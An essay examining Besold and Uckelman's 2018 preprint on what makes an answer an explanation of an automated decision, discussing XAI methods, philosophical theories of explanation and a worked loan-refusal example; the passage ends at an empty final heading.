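# Besold and Uckelman on what an explanation of an automated decision must be

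## What question did the paper raise, and what did explainable AI offer in 2018?

Banks, hospitals and public authorities use computer systems to make decisions about people, or to advise the staff who make them. Explainable AI (XAI) is research that tries to make AI systems understandable enough to give an explanation to people who ask why a decision about them was made. In *The What, the Why, and the How of Artificial Explanations*, posted to the preprint server arXiv on 21 August 2018, Besold and Uckelman asked what an answer must be like to count as an explanation.

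Suppose a bank refuses a woman a loan, and when she asks why, the clerk tells her that the algorithm rejected her application. This answer is true and gives a reason, since the algorithm's output did lead to the refusal, but she has learned nothing about what counted against her or what she could change. A child who asks why she must go to bed and hears "because I said so" is in the same position. For Besold and Uckelman, an explanation must improve the knowledge of the person who asked, whereas a reason or a cause can exist even if nobody grasps it.

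Unlike Besold and Uckelman, Cardiff University's blog post *AI regulation and the right to meaningful explanation. Pt 2* (2024) counts "because I said so" and "computer says no" as explanations, though crummy and evasive ones. This difference matters once somebody has a duty to explain. On the post's view, a bank that sends out "computer says no" has explained itself badly, while on Besold and Uckelman's view it has not explained itself at all.

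Besold and Uckelman think that justifying a decision by classical decision theory fails in real life, because the people who receive decisions do not reason as the theory assumes. In that theory, a rational agent picks the option with the highest expected utility, meaning the value of each possible outcome weighted by its probability.

Besold and Uckelman had laid the groundwork for this in an earlier joint article, *The Normativity of Rationality* (2018), published in the *Journal of Experimental & Theoretical Artificial Intelligence* as "Normative and Descriptive Rationality". They argued that "rationality" is used differently in the study of human beings and in AI. In the study of human beings, it is a standard for how people ought to reason. AI researchers also use it as a standard for their machines, but they base that standard on how people actually reason, since they want to build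 agents that reason like people.

Besold and Uckelman come from different disciplines. Tarek R. Besold lectured in data science at City, University of London before he moved to industry, and Sony AI's profile *Tarek Besold* places his expertise between AI and cognitive science. Sara L. Uckelman is a logician with a special interest in the Middle Ages, and Durham University's *Staff profile* lists her as a professor in its philosophy department.

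The paper appears never to have been published in a journal. The computer science bibliography dblp lists it only as a preprint, and neither Durham's list of Uckelman's work nor her own, *Publications*, includes it, though both include the rationality article. Besold seems to have made little use of it. *A historical perspective of explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Confalonieri, Coba and colleagues, 2021), a review he co-wrote, ends with a new list of properties that explanations should have and does not cite the preprint. The gap between philosophy and engineering that the paper tried to close is still open, according to *Put it to the Test* (Boge and Mosig, 2025), which reports little interaction between XAI and philosophical debates on scientific explanation.

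### Kinds of system and sources of opacity

The vocabulary of explainable AI was still loose in 2018. Two years earlier, the computer scientist Zachary Lipton had complained that "the term interpretability holds no agreed upon meaning", although machine-learning papers used it as if it were a technical term. Besold and two co-authors had already proposed a scheme in response, which the 2018 paper adopts.

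In *What Does Explainable AI Really Mean?*, Doran, Schulz and Besold (2017) began by counting how often terms such as "explain", "interpret" and "compreh" appeared in the proceedings of conferences on language processing, neural networks, computer vision and cognitive science from 2007 to 2016, and looking at which words appeared nearby. Cognitive scientists used "explain" far more often than researchers in the other fields, perhaps unsurprisingly, since their field tries to explain the mind. In the neural-network papers, the word appeared near methods, algorithms and results, and in the language-processing papers, near features, examples and words. They admit that this evidence is shallow, but it suggested to them that researchers were using one word both for finding out how a system works and for relating an output to a particular input.

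From this, Doran and colleagues divided AI systems into opaque, interpretable and comprehensible ones. An opaque system shows the user nothing of how it gets from input to output. An interpretable system lets her study the mathematics that connects the two, if she has the training. A comprehensible system gives her symbols, usually words or pictures, along with its output, and she can use them to work out how the output relates to the input. Their example is an image classifier that answers "factory" and also names objects it has detected in the picture. The user makes the connection by drawing on her own knowledge that these objects are often found together in factories.

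A system can be comprehensible in this sense even if its inner workings stay hidden. Doran and colleagues give the example of a doctor who tells a patient the diagnosis and the main indicators from the tests, without explaining how the tests work. To another doctor, she can explain the technical reasoning that led from the symptoms and results to the diagnosis, and the colleague can check it. Which explanation is better depends on the listener, and that became the central idea of the 2018 paper.

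The scheme did not settle the vocabulary. *Explaining Explanations in AI* (2018) defines interpretability as the degree to which a human can comprehend a model or decision, and so merges interpretability and comprehensibility, which Doran and colleagues had separated. The distinction is still useful in practice, because it lets one say that a bank's statisticians can interpret a scoring formula that means nothing to the applicant.

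Doran and colleagues also held that neither interpretable nor comprehensible systems yet give explanations. With both, the user must still work out the reasons for a decision from the available material, and two users with different background knowledge may reach different accounts of the same decision. A truly explainable system would produce the line of reasoning itself, for instance by passing its symbols to a reasoning program that uses stored knowledge about the subject. Besold and Uckelman keep this requirement and judge existing methods by it.

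The paper draws on a 2016 article by Jenna Burrell, who traces the opacity of automated systems to three sources. The first is deliberate secrecy, where a company or a state hides how a system works to protect itself and perhaps to deceive. The second is technical illiteracy, since most people cannot read code even when it is open to inspection. The third would remain even if everyone could read code, because the system optimises over a very large number of variables at once, and people do not reason in that way or on that scale. Besold and Uckelman think that secrecy can be hard to remove and that removing it is not always desirable, but they expect explanation facilities to help with the other two. This hope is more plausible for illiteracy than for the mismatch of scale. A summary in plain words can spare the applicant from reading code, but a summary short enough for her to follow must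 leave out most of a computation over thousands of variables.

Another distinction comes from Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi's legal scholarship on the EU's data protection law. One can explain how a lending system makes decisions in general, including what it takes into account, what logic it follows and what consequences it may have. Or one can explain a single decision, such as why this applicant, with her income and her record, was refused. An applicant asking about her own refusal wants the second kind of explanation, and a leaflet on how the bank scores loans would not answer her. Both kinds are possible after the system has decided, but normally only the general kind is possible before. The exception is a model so simple and so fully specified in advance that anyone can work out beforehand what it will do with a given case, such as a rule that refuses everybody with an income below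 a fixed sum.

### The methods on offer

The oldest methods in the survey belong to the expert systems of the 1970s and 1980s, programs that applied rules supplied by human specialists. MYCIN, the best known, advised doctors on infections and their treatment. It used rules of the form "if these conditions hold, conclude this", and could report how it had used them. According to Confalonieri and colleagues, a doctor could type "why" to move up the chain of reasoning towards the goal that a step served, or "how" to move down the chain and see how the program had reached a conclusion.

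MYCIN's rules were entirely open to view, but William Clancey, who tried to use them for teaching, doubted in 1983 that they were suitable. One of his examples was a rule against giving the antibiotic tetracycline to children under eight. The program could display the rule but not the reason for it, which is that the drug stains growing teeth, because the rule worked without the reason and nobody had needed to write it down. Later designers therefore proposed separating the part of a system that solves the problem from the part that communicates the solution. Confalonieri and colleagues add that a trace of rules is useful mainly to the engineers who maintain a system and of little use to lay users.

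Two learning methods bring human knowledge into training. In one, argument-based machine learning, experts attach arguments to selected training examples. A loan officer might note on a past refusal that the applicant had missed several payments. The program then learns rules that take account of these arguments, and it can include the arguments in what it shows. Besold and Uckelman grant that this gives more explanation than standard methods do, but they object that the method includes no check on whether users understand the resulting rules.

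Explanation-based learning starts from a general theory of its subject. For example, given a theory of what makes a borrower able to repay, a program would prove that the theory covered a particular past borrower, then keep the conditions used in the proof as a more specialised rule. This proof is the "explanation" in the name. Besold and Uckelman object that a correct proof can still be far from what a person would recognise as an account of causes or mechanisms.

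Statisticians had their own candidates for interpretable models. A linear regression computes a score as a weighted sum,

score = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + … + bₙxₙ,

where each x is a feature such as income or years in the present job, and each b is the weight that the model has learned for it. A generalised additive model replaces the weights with curves,

score = b₀ + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + fₙ(xₙ),

so that, for example, an extra thousand pounds of income may count for a lot at the bottom of the scale and for nothing at the top. In both models one can read off what each feature contributed to a given applicant's score. Besold and Uckelman accept this as interpretability, and for the bank's own purposes they think it may be enough. They deny that it explains anything to the end user, because the property belongs to the mathematics and the model has no part that turns it into an answer for her.

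The remaining approach keeps the complicated model and builds a simpler one to describe it. Researchers had pruned large decision trees to smaller ones, distilled neural networks into trees, and extracted "M-of-N" rules, which apply when a given number of conditions on a list hold. One example is Trepan, an algorithm that Mark Craven and Jude Shavlik published in 1995. Confalonieri and colleagues describe it as growing a decision tree whose labels come from the trained network rather than the original data. At each branching point, Trepan finds the single feature that best separates cases the network labels differently. It adds more features to the test, in M-of-N form, as long as the separation improves, then divides the cases and repeats the search in each branch. Trepan doesn't use the network's internals, so it works even when the owner keeps them secret.

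The usual measure of success is fidelity, or how closely the simple model reproduces the behaviour of the complicated one. If a tree agrees with a bank's network on 95 of 100 applicants, its fidelity on them is 95 per cent, whether or not the network's decisions were correct. For the other five, the tree would provide a reason for a decision that the network did not make. Even where the two agree, the tree may have reached the answer in a different way.

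Besold and Uckelman consider that trade acceptable only for some uses and users. Where legal liability is at stake, an account that abstracts from the system's real workings may not be adequate. They also note that extracted trees and rules tend to remain technical, so readers still need a fair amount of expertise. Sarker, Xie and colleagues (2017) had reached a similar judgement about rule extraction in *Explaining Trained Neural Networks with Semantic Web Technologies*. They attributed the problem to the rules' simple propositional form and proposed connecting a network's inputs and outputs to large public stores of background knowledge.

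The survey omits LIME and SHAP, which many practitioners were using by 2018. Both methods take one output of a model and score each input feature by how much it contributed. They work on a single decision after it has been made, which is what the refused applicant wants. Besold and Uckelman would probably have objected, as others have, that somebody else must still turn the list of scores into an explanation. *Entropy-based Logic Explanations of Neural Networks* (2021) goes further. It grants that feature scores are efficient to compute and widely used, but points out that they do not show how a network combines the features.

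### Two claims that have aged

Besold and Uckelman make two empirical claims about deep learning, the training of neural networks with many layers, that need checking against later work. One is that interpretable methods generally perform worse, often by a wide margin, and sometimes cannot do the task at all. They infer that competing companies will sell accurate systems that people cannot interpret, unless regulation or the market gives them a reason not to.

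The claim has held up for images, speech and free text, where no interpretable model is nearly as accurate as the large neural networks now used. Researchers have tried to reduce the trade-off between accuracy and interpretability by building interpretability in from the start. For example, the network in *Entropy-based Logic Explanations of Neural Networks* works on concepts that people can name, and is constrained so that its designers can derive simple logical formulas from its predictions.

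Lending decisions mostly rest on another sort of data, tables of income, debts and repayment history, and the claim looks much weaker there. *Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-off* (Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues, 2025) compared seven recent additive models with seven common machine-learning models on twenty tabular data sets and found no strict trade-off between predictive performance and interpretability. A bank that runs an opaque model on such data cannot simply assume that accuracy requires it. But in *Justifiability and AI*, Babic, Cohen and Savulescu (2026) still name finance, with health care and criminal justice, among the areas where opacity is a serious problem. If performance is not the only reason for opacity in finance, secrecy and habit are likely candidates.

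The other claim is in a footnote. Deep networks learn their own internal representations of the input, and Besold and Uckelman write that no method ensures that these refer to anything a human would find meaningful. They add that any claimed match between a network's layers and human concepts is "either accidental or misleading". This was already a strong claim in 2018, and it is hard to reconcile with Besold's earlier work, since Doran and colleagues had listed pictures of what the units in an image network respond to among their examples of comprehensible systems. The wording had softened by 2021, when Confalonieri and colleagues wrote in their review that individual neurons "do not necessarily" stand for a recognisable concept.

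The best way to test whether a label fits part of a network is to change that part, because a label that matches only by accident should not predict the effect. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic looked for "features", patterns of activity spread over many neurons, in one of the company's language models. They asked the model for the capital of the state containing Dallas. It answered Austin, and they found features between the question and the answer that they identified with Texas. When they replaced these with features for California, the model answered Sacramento. This result would be unlikely if the Texas label matched only by accident.

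After this result, the footnote's blanket dismissal of every claimed match no longer holds, but Besold and Uckelman are still right that nothing guarantees a human meaning for what a network has learned. Lindsey and colleagues report that their method gave them satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and a researcher who names a feature can still get it wrong.

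## When does a reason count as an explanation?

Besold and Uckelman deny that a regression formula explains a refusal to the applicant. They rely on a view of explanation that they contrast with the standard philosophical one. Philosophers call the thing to be explained the explanandum, and what somebody offers to explain it the explanans. On a realist account, an explanation succeeds only if a real relation holds between the two, whoever is asking. If missed payments led to the refusal, they explain it, even if nobody tells the applicant. Besold and Uckelman want an account of what they call practical explanation, which is explanation as people ask for it and use it in ordinary life.

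### Nozick's relation

Besold and Uckelman take their example of realism from Robert Nozick's book *Philosophical Explanations*, in a chapter on why there is something rather than nothing. Nozick posits a relation, "correctly explains", with three properties. It is irreflexive, meaning that nothing explains itself. It is asymmetric, so if the missed payments explain the refusal, the refusal does not explain the missed payments. It is also transitive, so if losing her job explains the missed payments, and they explain the refusal, then losing her job explains the refusal. The relation therefore orders truths so that no chain of explanations loops back on itself, and it includes explanations that nobody has found.

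Besold and Uckelman object that Nozick gives no argument that explanation is a relation of this type, and does not say whether it relates facts, propositions, objects or something else. They also object that he does not argue for the three properties, each of which they think has a counterexample. Their last objection is that his relation gives no way to tell an explanation from a mere reason.

Besold and Uckelman's complaint about what the relation connects is the weakest, since they themselves summarize it as ordering truths. Nozick also asks about truths that lack a further explanation, in the chapter quoted at length in the blog post *Greene on Nozick on nothing* (2011). Their complaint that an argument is missing is fairer, though others have supplied one. Kappes, in *Self-Explanation and Empty-Base Explanation*, argues for irreflexivity as follows: if one thing explains another, the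 second is so because of the first; nothing is so because of itself; therefore nothing explains itself. He admits that the middle step comes close to assuming the conclusion.

Besold and Uckelman argue against irreflexivity, the rule that nothing explains itself, by appealing to brute facts, which they say are their own explanations. Nozick uses the term differently. In the passage that *Greene on Nozick on nothing* quotes, a brute fact just happens to be so, and there is "no explanation (or reason)" for it. The post criticizes Nozick from the standpoint of medieval theology, and holds that God's existence would explain itself and therefore would not be a brute fact. Nozick and the post both treat "brute" and "self-explaining" as opposites, and a fact that has no explanation is not a counterexample to irreflexivity.

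*An Axiological Ultimate Explanation for Existence* (Moghri 2023) recounts Nozick's suggestion that a principle might explain itself by being an instance of itself. The sentence "Every sentence of exactly eight words is true" applies to itself because it has eight words, though it is plainly false. Nozick's serious candidate is the principle that all possible worlds obtain. If the principle's obtaining is itself one of the possibilities, the principle applies to itself. He concedes that this would not prove the principle, only explain it if it were true. Critics reply that it would not explain the principle either. If someone asks why you went to the gym, saying that you stayed at home in another possible world does not answer the question.

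If Nozick's suggestion works, his stipulation that nothing explains itself is too strong. Kappes offers a way to keep most of it by separating the reasons in an explanation from the link that connects them to the result. In the loan case, the missed payments are the reason, and the bank's rule about missed payments is the link. People sometimes say that the rule explains the refusal too, and Kappes thinks a law could explain itself in that wider sense. He leaves the ban on self-explanation in place for the narrower sense of "because", which covers only the reasons.

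The counterexample to asymmetry comes from mathematics. The Axiom of Choice is the principle that, given any collection of non-empty sets, one can pick a member from each. Zorn's Lemma is the principle that if every chain in a partially ordered set has an upper bound, the set has a member with nothing above it. Mathematicians can prove each from the other. Besold and Uckelman infer that each, together with the proof, can explain the other, and that the direction depends partly on which one a person met first. But then the explanation still goes in only one direction for any one student, so the example is a better reason to add the person to the explanatory relation than to drop asymmetry. A realist can also deny that every proof explains. Moghri notes that mathematicians distinguish proofs that explain from proofs that only prove, and that the philosopher Marc Lange thinks this distinction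 is more than a matter of taste.

The long chain is more troublesome. Besold and Uckelman say it is easy to construct a series in which each item explains the next but the first does not explain the last. They give no example, but the loan case provides one. The bank refused the woman because she had missed payments. She missed them because she lost her job, she lost her job because her factory closed, and the factory closed because a foreign buyer went bankrupt. Few people would accept the foreign bankruptcy as the explanation of the refusal. The realist can answer that it is part of the full explanation but not worth mentioning to her. He can also give up transitivity and remain a realist, because a real relation between two facts need not carry over to a third.

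This last point limits the whole critique. Nozick asserts his relation in passing while pursuing another question, but other realists built detailed theories that Besold and Uckelman do not discuss. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *20th Century Theories of Scientific Explanation* describes the most influential, due to Carl Hempel. For Hempel, an explanation is an argument with true premises, at least one of which is a law of nature that the argument needs, and its conclusion is a statement of what is to be explained. The relation therefore connects sentences, and Hempel says such an argument gives understanding because it shows that the event was to be expected. His model has other problems, but the four complaints against Nozick do not apply to it. They also do not apply to the theory of Wesley Salmon, who looked instead to the causes that produce an event.

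According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Hempel and Salmon both accepted that an account using general relativity may enlighten a physicist and mean nothing to a layperson. They treated this as a fact about communication and left it out of the theory of explanation. To refute them, one would have to show that whether one thing explains another still varies with people's interests, even after it is settled exactly what needs explaining. Besold and Uckelman do not quite attempt this. They even allow that one need not abandon Nozick's relation entirely, since a real relation between two events is sometimes enough for an explanation, though it is not necessary.

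### Why is that car red?

Besold and Uckelman begin their positive account with a question that has five possible answers. Each answer could be a reason for the car's colour, and a footnote gives a setting for each.

| Answer | Setting in which it explains |
|---|---|
| It reflects light of roughly 625–740 nanometres | A school physics class watching cars go by |
| Someone painted it red | Police searching for a blue car find its number plate on a red one |
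| No one painted it blue | A workshop with an order to turn red cars blue |
| Red is its owner's favourite colour | A dealership selling a red version of a usually blue model |
| The dealer had no cars of another colour | A conversation about the new car of someone who usually prefers other colours |

Which reason counts as an explanation depends on what the asker knows and believes, why she asks this question and not another, and what she hopes to do with the answer. Besold and Uckelman call this the epistemic dimension. They then state three conditions that a reason must meet to count as a practical explanation.

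The reason must be relevant to the purpose of the question. Someone who asks for an explanation has an "epistemic longing", a felt desire to know more than she does. That desire also limits what kind of answer will satisfy her. Someone who wants to know what a thing is for will not be content with an account of how it works.

The reason must also give the hearer the power to act in a more informed way. Besold and Uckelman take this from the way scientists speak of a theory's explanatory power, which they read as the power to do things with the theory, such as make new predictions. A person with no concept of wavelengths can do nothing with the answer about reflected light, so it does not explain anything to her. The condition needs a generous reading, because nobody can act on the extinction of the dinosaurs, yet an asteroid impact explains it. If "acting" includes understanding more than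 before, as their examples suggest, such cases meet the condition, but it then rules out much less.

Finally, the reason must be approximately true, but it need not be strictly true. Besold and Uckelman differ most clearly from Hempel on this point, because he requires an explanation's premises to be true without qualification.

These conditions select explanations from among reasons, but Besold and Uckelman never say what makes something a reason for an event. Suppose a friend tells the refused applicant that the bank next door is more generous. This is true, useful, and relevant to her purpose, but it does not explain the refusal. Besold and Uckelman can exclude it only by saying that it was not a reason for the refusal. The natural way to spell that out is to say that the other bank's generosity played no part in bringing the refusal about, which is also what a realist would say.

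One consequence Besold and Uckelman draw from their account is that a single event can have several unconnected explanations. They name the philosopher Jaegwon Kim as a forerunner in stressing an epistemic dimension, though he meant something different by it. Kim allows more than one explanation of an event only if somebody can say how they are related. Besold and Uckelman see no need for this requirement, and ask why anyone should expect a theory relating people's favourite colours to the light that cars reflect.

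In the car example, the relation is easy to find. An owner who likes red picks a car that somebody painted red, and the paint reflects red light. Kim's demand is also useful in practice because it shows when explanations compete. If the dealer had only red cars, the owner's taste may have made no difference. A loan applicant who is told both that her income was too low and that she had missed payments has the same problem. Unless she learns whether either reason alone would have been enough for a refusal, she cannot tell whether paying her bills on time will get her the loan.

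The other consequence is that nobody can determine whether something is an explanation for someone else, because each person's knowledge is private. Besold and Uckelman infer that no single answer from a machine is sure to explain its decision to everybody. The conclusion is plausible, but the premise is too strong. They themselves judge that the answer about wavelengths fails for someone without the concept, and teachers make such judgements daily by asking pupils to use what they have heard. People's standards are not wholly private either. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites psychological experiments in which subjects tended to prefer explanations that appeal to stable relationships. A safer claim is that one person can judge what explains something to another, but can get it wrong.

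### Van Fraassen and the charge that anything goes

The closest earlier account, which Besold and Uckelman do not cite, is Bas van Fraassen's in *The Scientific Image* (1980). He treated explanations as answers to why-questions. Each question has a topic, which is the fact in question, and a contrast class, which is the alternatives with which the asker compares it. Someone who asks "Why did Adam eat the apple?" may want to know why Adam and not somebody else ate it, or why he ate the apple and not something else. Each question also has a relevance relation, which determines the kind of answer the asker wants. This may be a cause in one setting and a purpose in another.

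Specifying the comparison behind a question is more exact than referring to its "context". The police, who expected a blue car, ask why it is red and want to know what event changed its colour. The dealer's customer asks why this car is red when others of the model are blue. Likewise, an applicant who asks why the bank refused her may be comparing the refusal with an approval, or comparing herself with a neighbour who got a loan. In the second case, the answer cannot be something she and the neighbour have in common. Unlike Besold and Uckelman, van Fraassen requires the answer to be true.

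Van Fraassen argued that context can reverse the direction of an explanation. Ordinarily a tower's height explains the length of its shadow, not the other way around. In his story, a builder chose the tower's height so that its shadow would reach a certain length, and van Fraassen concluded that in this case the shadow's length explains the tower's height. Critics answered that the builder's wish explains the height, and that this wish came before both the tower and the shadow.

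Philip Kitcher and Wesley Salmon made a more general objection in *Van Fraassen on Explanation* (1987, republished as Kitcher and Salmon 1997). Van Fraassen's formal definition places no limit on the relevance relation. If someone asks why John F. Kennedy died on 22 November 1963 and not on another day that year, and the relevance relation is "astral influence", then a true description of the positions of the planets counts as an explanation. They concluded that on such a theory "almost anything can explain almost anything". They added that if van Fraassen restricts relevance to prevent this, he must admit that theories can have an objective merit beyond fitting what people observe, which he denies.

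Lloyd and Anderson (1993) replied in *Empiricism, Objectivity, and Explanation* that this misreads van Fraassen. In his account, accepted science first determines which factors can be relevant, and the context then selects among them. Since accepted science has no place for astral influence, he would reject the question about Kennedy, just as his critics would. In response to the dilemma, Lloyd and Anderson argue that everyone, realist or not, can only rely on the best current theories to tell which relations are objective.

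The reply handles the example, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that it makes a scientific explanation more or less any answer that uses approved science. Such a theory gives no guidance when scientists agree that a model is true but disagree about whether it is explanatory.

Besold and Uckelman anticipate the objection that their account lets anything count as an explanation in the right context, and they answer it differently. They say one can still tell good explanations from bad ones, because good ones fit better with the relevant knowledge and so come closer to the truth. But a description of the planets on the day Kennedy died may be true even though it is false that he died because of their positions. The test therefore works only if it covers the connection between explanans and explanandum as well as the explanans itself, which means accepting the realist's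 view that this connection is true or false whoever is asking.

This is the account's most serious gap for automated decisions. Suppose the bank writes to the applicant that she has moved house twice in a year. The statement is true, and it is consistent with accepted knowledge about credit, since lenders do consider such things. But if the system never used her addresses, the letter does not explain why the bank refused her.

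### Causes first, then the listener

Harding, Gerstenberg and Icard (2025), in *A Communication-First Account of Explanation*, close the gap while still taking the listener into account. They assume that a "because" answer is true only if it cites an actual cause. The answer is better the more it helps the listener achieve their goals, compared with hearing nothing.

In Besold and Uckelman's example, a thatched house catches fire in a drought. Bob knows about the thatch and the drought but not which of them causes fires. He considers four possibilities equally likely: only thatch matters, only drought matters, a fire requires both, or either is enough. His own roof is thatched, and he wonders whether to replace it. Replacing it is worth 0 to him in every case, while keeping it is worth 1 if only drought matters and −1 otherwise. Suppose a fire in fact requires both. Then "because the roof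 was thatched" and "because there was a drought" are both true, and each rules out one of his four possibilities.

The two answers are equally informative, but the one about the thatch is more useful to Bob. Harding and colleagues model a listener who is more likely to choose the option that looks better, but doesn't always choose it. If the parameter for the listener's reliability is set to 1 and Bob takes what he hears at face value, their formula gives a probability of 0.62 that he replaces the roof if he hears nothing, 0.73 if he hears about the thatch and 0.58 if he hears about the drought. Replacing the roof is the right choice, so the answer about the drought, though true, is slightly worse for him than no answer.

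Harding and colleagues apply this to a case that van Fraassen borrowed from N. R. Hanson. A physician attributes a road death to haemorrhage, a barrister to a negligent driver, a carriage-builder to a faulty brake and a town planner to tall shrubbery at the turning. Van Fraassen concluded from these different answers that relevance itself changes with context. Harding and colleagues reply that all four cite parts of the same causal story, each choosing the part their audience can use. Most of the answers about the red car also fit this reading, though reflecting red light may be what being red consists in rather than a cause of it.

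The theory keeps most of what Besold and Uckelman wanted, including the idea that an explanation depends on what the listener knows and intends to do, and it can explain why the letter about the house moves fails. But in its examples, the speaker knows all the causes and wants only to help. A bank defending a refusal may not want to help, and it may not know the causes if its model is opaque.

XAI methods, too, have assumptions about explanation built into them. Mattioli, Petersen and colleagues (2025), in *Onto-Epistemological Analysis of AI Explanations*, examined the papers that introduced well-known methods and found that many treat an explanation as something that exists apart from the user. The simplest method computes gradients, which measure how much the output would change if each input changed slightly. A gradient has the same value whether or not anyone understands it. They also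 classify LIME and SHAP as realist in this sense, although these methods describe the model only from a limited standpoint.

Other methods fit the realist picture less well. Layer-wise relevance propagation divides a model's output into contributions from each input. Mattioli and colleagues class it as mind-dependent because its designers stipulated what an explanation should be and defended the results largely by how they looked to people. Integrated Gradients explains an input only relative to a baseline, a second input chosen for comparison. The baseline plays much the same role as van Fraassen's contrast class, but it is usually chosen by the engineer, often as a row of zeros, rather than by the person asking the question. Mattioli and colleagues grant that the boundaries of their classification are not always clear. Whether or not they are realist, none of these methods takes the applicant's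 knowledge or purpose as an input, so two people with the same file would receive the same output whatever they wanted to know.

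## What must a machine's explanation do for the person who receives it?

Besold and Uckelman end their paper with four criteria for the explanations that AI systems give. They take the first two from the computing literature and add the other two from their own account of practical explanation.

1. Communicative effectiveness: the user can understand the explanation and its consequences well enough to deal with the system better afterwards.
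2. Accuracy sufficiency: the explanation is accurate enough for the system, the user and the context, though it need not be perfectly accurate.
3. Truth sufficiency: the explanation is truthful enough, though it need not be perfectly truthful.
4. Epistemic satisfaction: the explanation ends the user's epistemic longing, so that she feels her search has succeeded.

Each criterion is necessary and none is enough alone. Besold and Uckelman hold that all four together are sufficient for an effective explanation.

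The first criterion goes back to Donald Michie, who in 1988 sorted learning programs into three grades. A weak learner predicts better as it gets more data. A strong learner also expresses what it has learned in symbols, such as rules. An ultra-strong learner also teaches its user, who then performs better than after studying the data alone. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) points out that this last grade makes explanation an empirical question, because one can test whether people correctly use what they were told.

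Besold and Uckelman ask less of an explanation than Michie did. The user must be able to act better after receiving it, but they don't require a comparison with people who studied the data. A loan applicant never sees the lender's data, so the natural comparison for her is with an applicant who received no explanation.

Accuracy and truthfulness, the two middle criteria, are harder to tell apart. Besold and Uckelman defend both by saying that some precision may be worth giving up for an explanation that people can follow. One could let accuracy mean fidelity to the system and truthfulness mean correctness about the world. Suppose a lender's records wrongly show that an applicant has just moved house. "You have just moved, and that counted against you" is then accurate about the system's reasoning but false about her. Besold and Uckelman do not make this distinction, and they do not say how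 much accuracy or truthfulness is enough.

The fourth criterion fits badly with a view Besold and Uckelman report from Doran and colleagues, that trust and confidence are doubtful requirements because they depend on the user's attitudes, past experience and culture. The feeling of having found an answer presumably depends on much the same things.

### Four answers to a refused applicant

Suppose a lender scores applicants by this formula:

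score = income in thousands of pounds − debt payments as a percentage of income − 3 if the applicant has recently moved

The lender approves anyone who scores 0 or more. One applicant earns £30,000, spends 42 per cent of it on debt payments and has recently moved. Her score is 30 − 42 − 3 = −15, so the lender refuses her. The table shows grades for four things the lender could tell her. The lender's records about her are correct, so the table has a single column for accuracy and truth.

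| Answer | Can she understand it and act better? | Is it accurate and true enough? | Is she satisfied? |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The algorithm said no" | No, it gives her nothing to change | True, but too empty for her purpose | Probably not |
| The full formula | Only if she can work with it | Yes | Depends on her |
| "Your debt share is too high, get it below 30%" | She understands it, but can follow it and still be refused | The first half is true, the second is wrong for her | Probably, until she applies again |
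| "With your other details unchanged, get it to 27%" | Yes | Yes | Probably |

The third answer is the dangerous one because she has no reason to doubt it, yet following it would get her refused again. It is clear and names the biggest problem. But if she cut her payments by £3,600 a year, from 42 to 30 per cent, she would still score only 30 − 30 − 3 = −3. At 29 per cent she would score −2. She would have to cut another £900 a year after the first £3,600 to reach 27 per cent and a score of 0.

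The writer of the third answer simplified the formula by dropping its smallest term, which gave a target of 30 per cent that would have been right for somebody with the same income who had not moved. The error of 3 points matters, though it is small beside the shortfall of 15, because it falls just where refusal turns into approval. If she had only wanted to know what counted most against her, "your debt share is too high" would have been accurate enough. Whether an explanation is accurate enough therefore depends on what the person will do with it.

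Together, the four criteria rule out the third answer. But the applicant can directly check only one of them, her own satisfaction, so somebody who knows the formula has to check the rest.

The fourth answer serves her purpose best, but it leaves out a good deal. She wouldn't learn from it that she could also qualify by keeping her payments as they are and raising her income to about £37,100, or that the move counted. If the lender had recorded the move by mistake, she would cut her debts further than she needed to and never find the error.

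An explanation can meet all four of Besold and Uckelman's criteria and still give the applicant no way to contest the decision. They come close to this problem when they discuss a 2009 paper by Stumpf and co-workers, who wanted users to be able to tell a system what was wrong with its reasoning. To do that, users need an explanation that lets them find the mistake. Besold and Uckelman note that this goes beyond what makes an explanation useful, and they do not require two-way communication.

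### Who is asking?

A loan officer could get the 27 per cent figure from the full formula in seconds, and an engineer looking for a fault would need the formula itself. Besold and Uckelman write their criteria for "the user", but they mostly have in mind the person the decision is about, who may never use the system.

Langer, Oster and colleagues (2021), in *What Do We Want From Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)?*, distinguish users, such as loan officers and doctors, from developers, affected parties, the organisations that deploy a system, and regulators. From more than 100 publications, they collected what each group is supposed to want from explanations. Developers want to find errors and improve performance, while affected parties want fair and ethical treatment. Deployers want a system that people accept and that complies with the law, and regulators want to know who is accountable.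 Langer and colleagues used common sense to assign some of these wishes to groups, and most of the publications only asserted that explanations would meet them.

Sokol and Flach (2021), in *Explainability Is in the Mind of the Beholder*, define a system as explainable to a particular group if people in that group come to understand it by reasoning from what they can see of it and what they already know. By that definition, the formula may be explainable to the lender's staff but not to many of its applicants, even if the lender publishes it.

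Doran and colleagues' example of a doctor shows how far an explainer may adapt. The doctor gives a patient less technical detail than she gives a colleague. Doran and colleagues do not think her explanation to the patient has to be complete. She may build on the patient's own ideas about the illness, even if these are incomplete and partly wrong, and she may leave out worrying details that make no difference to the treatment. Besold and Uckelman accept this. But the doctor has to know which details make no difference, and an explainer can easily get that wrong, as in the loan example, where the recent move looked like one of them.

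There has been less research on what affected people want to know. Schmude, Koesten and colleagues (2024), in *Information That Matters*, interviewed 24 people, each about one of two systems. One was an algorithm that predicted job-seekers' chances of finding work, which was piloted in Austria but never put into regular use. The other was a wristband that detects falls among elderly people. Each participant could question a researcher for half an hour, and for the second fifteen minutes also had a list of questions based on what AI practitioners ask. Participants then voted on whether the system should be adopted.

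Participants asked 187 questions about the system's specifications, such as its features and its errors, but they asked many of these only after seeing the list. Another 89 questions were about how people would use the system in practice, 69 were about its context, and 43 were about its data. In the employment case, participants often asked which personal features the algorithm considered. They also asked what the system was for and how it would affect conversations between job-seekers and the consultants who advise them. Across both cases, only six questions were about how the system would handle a particular example.

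That last number is weak evidence about refused applicants, because the participants were voting on a system, none of them had received a decision from it, and half of the employment group were consultants. The participants' questions about purpose are more relevant to the four criteria. An applicant may want to know why the lender counts a recent move at all. An account of how the system reached her score won't tell her, because the people who chose the formula made that decision. If this is what she longs to know, the system may be unable to satisfy her, however well it explains its own reasoning.

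### Do people do better with explanations?

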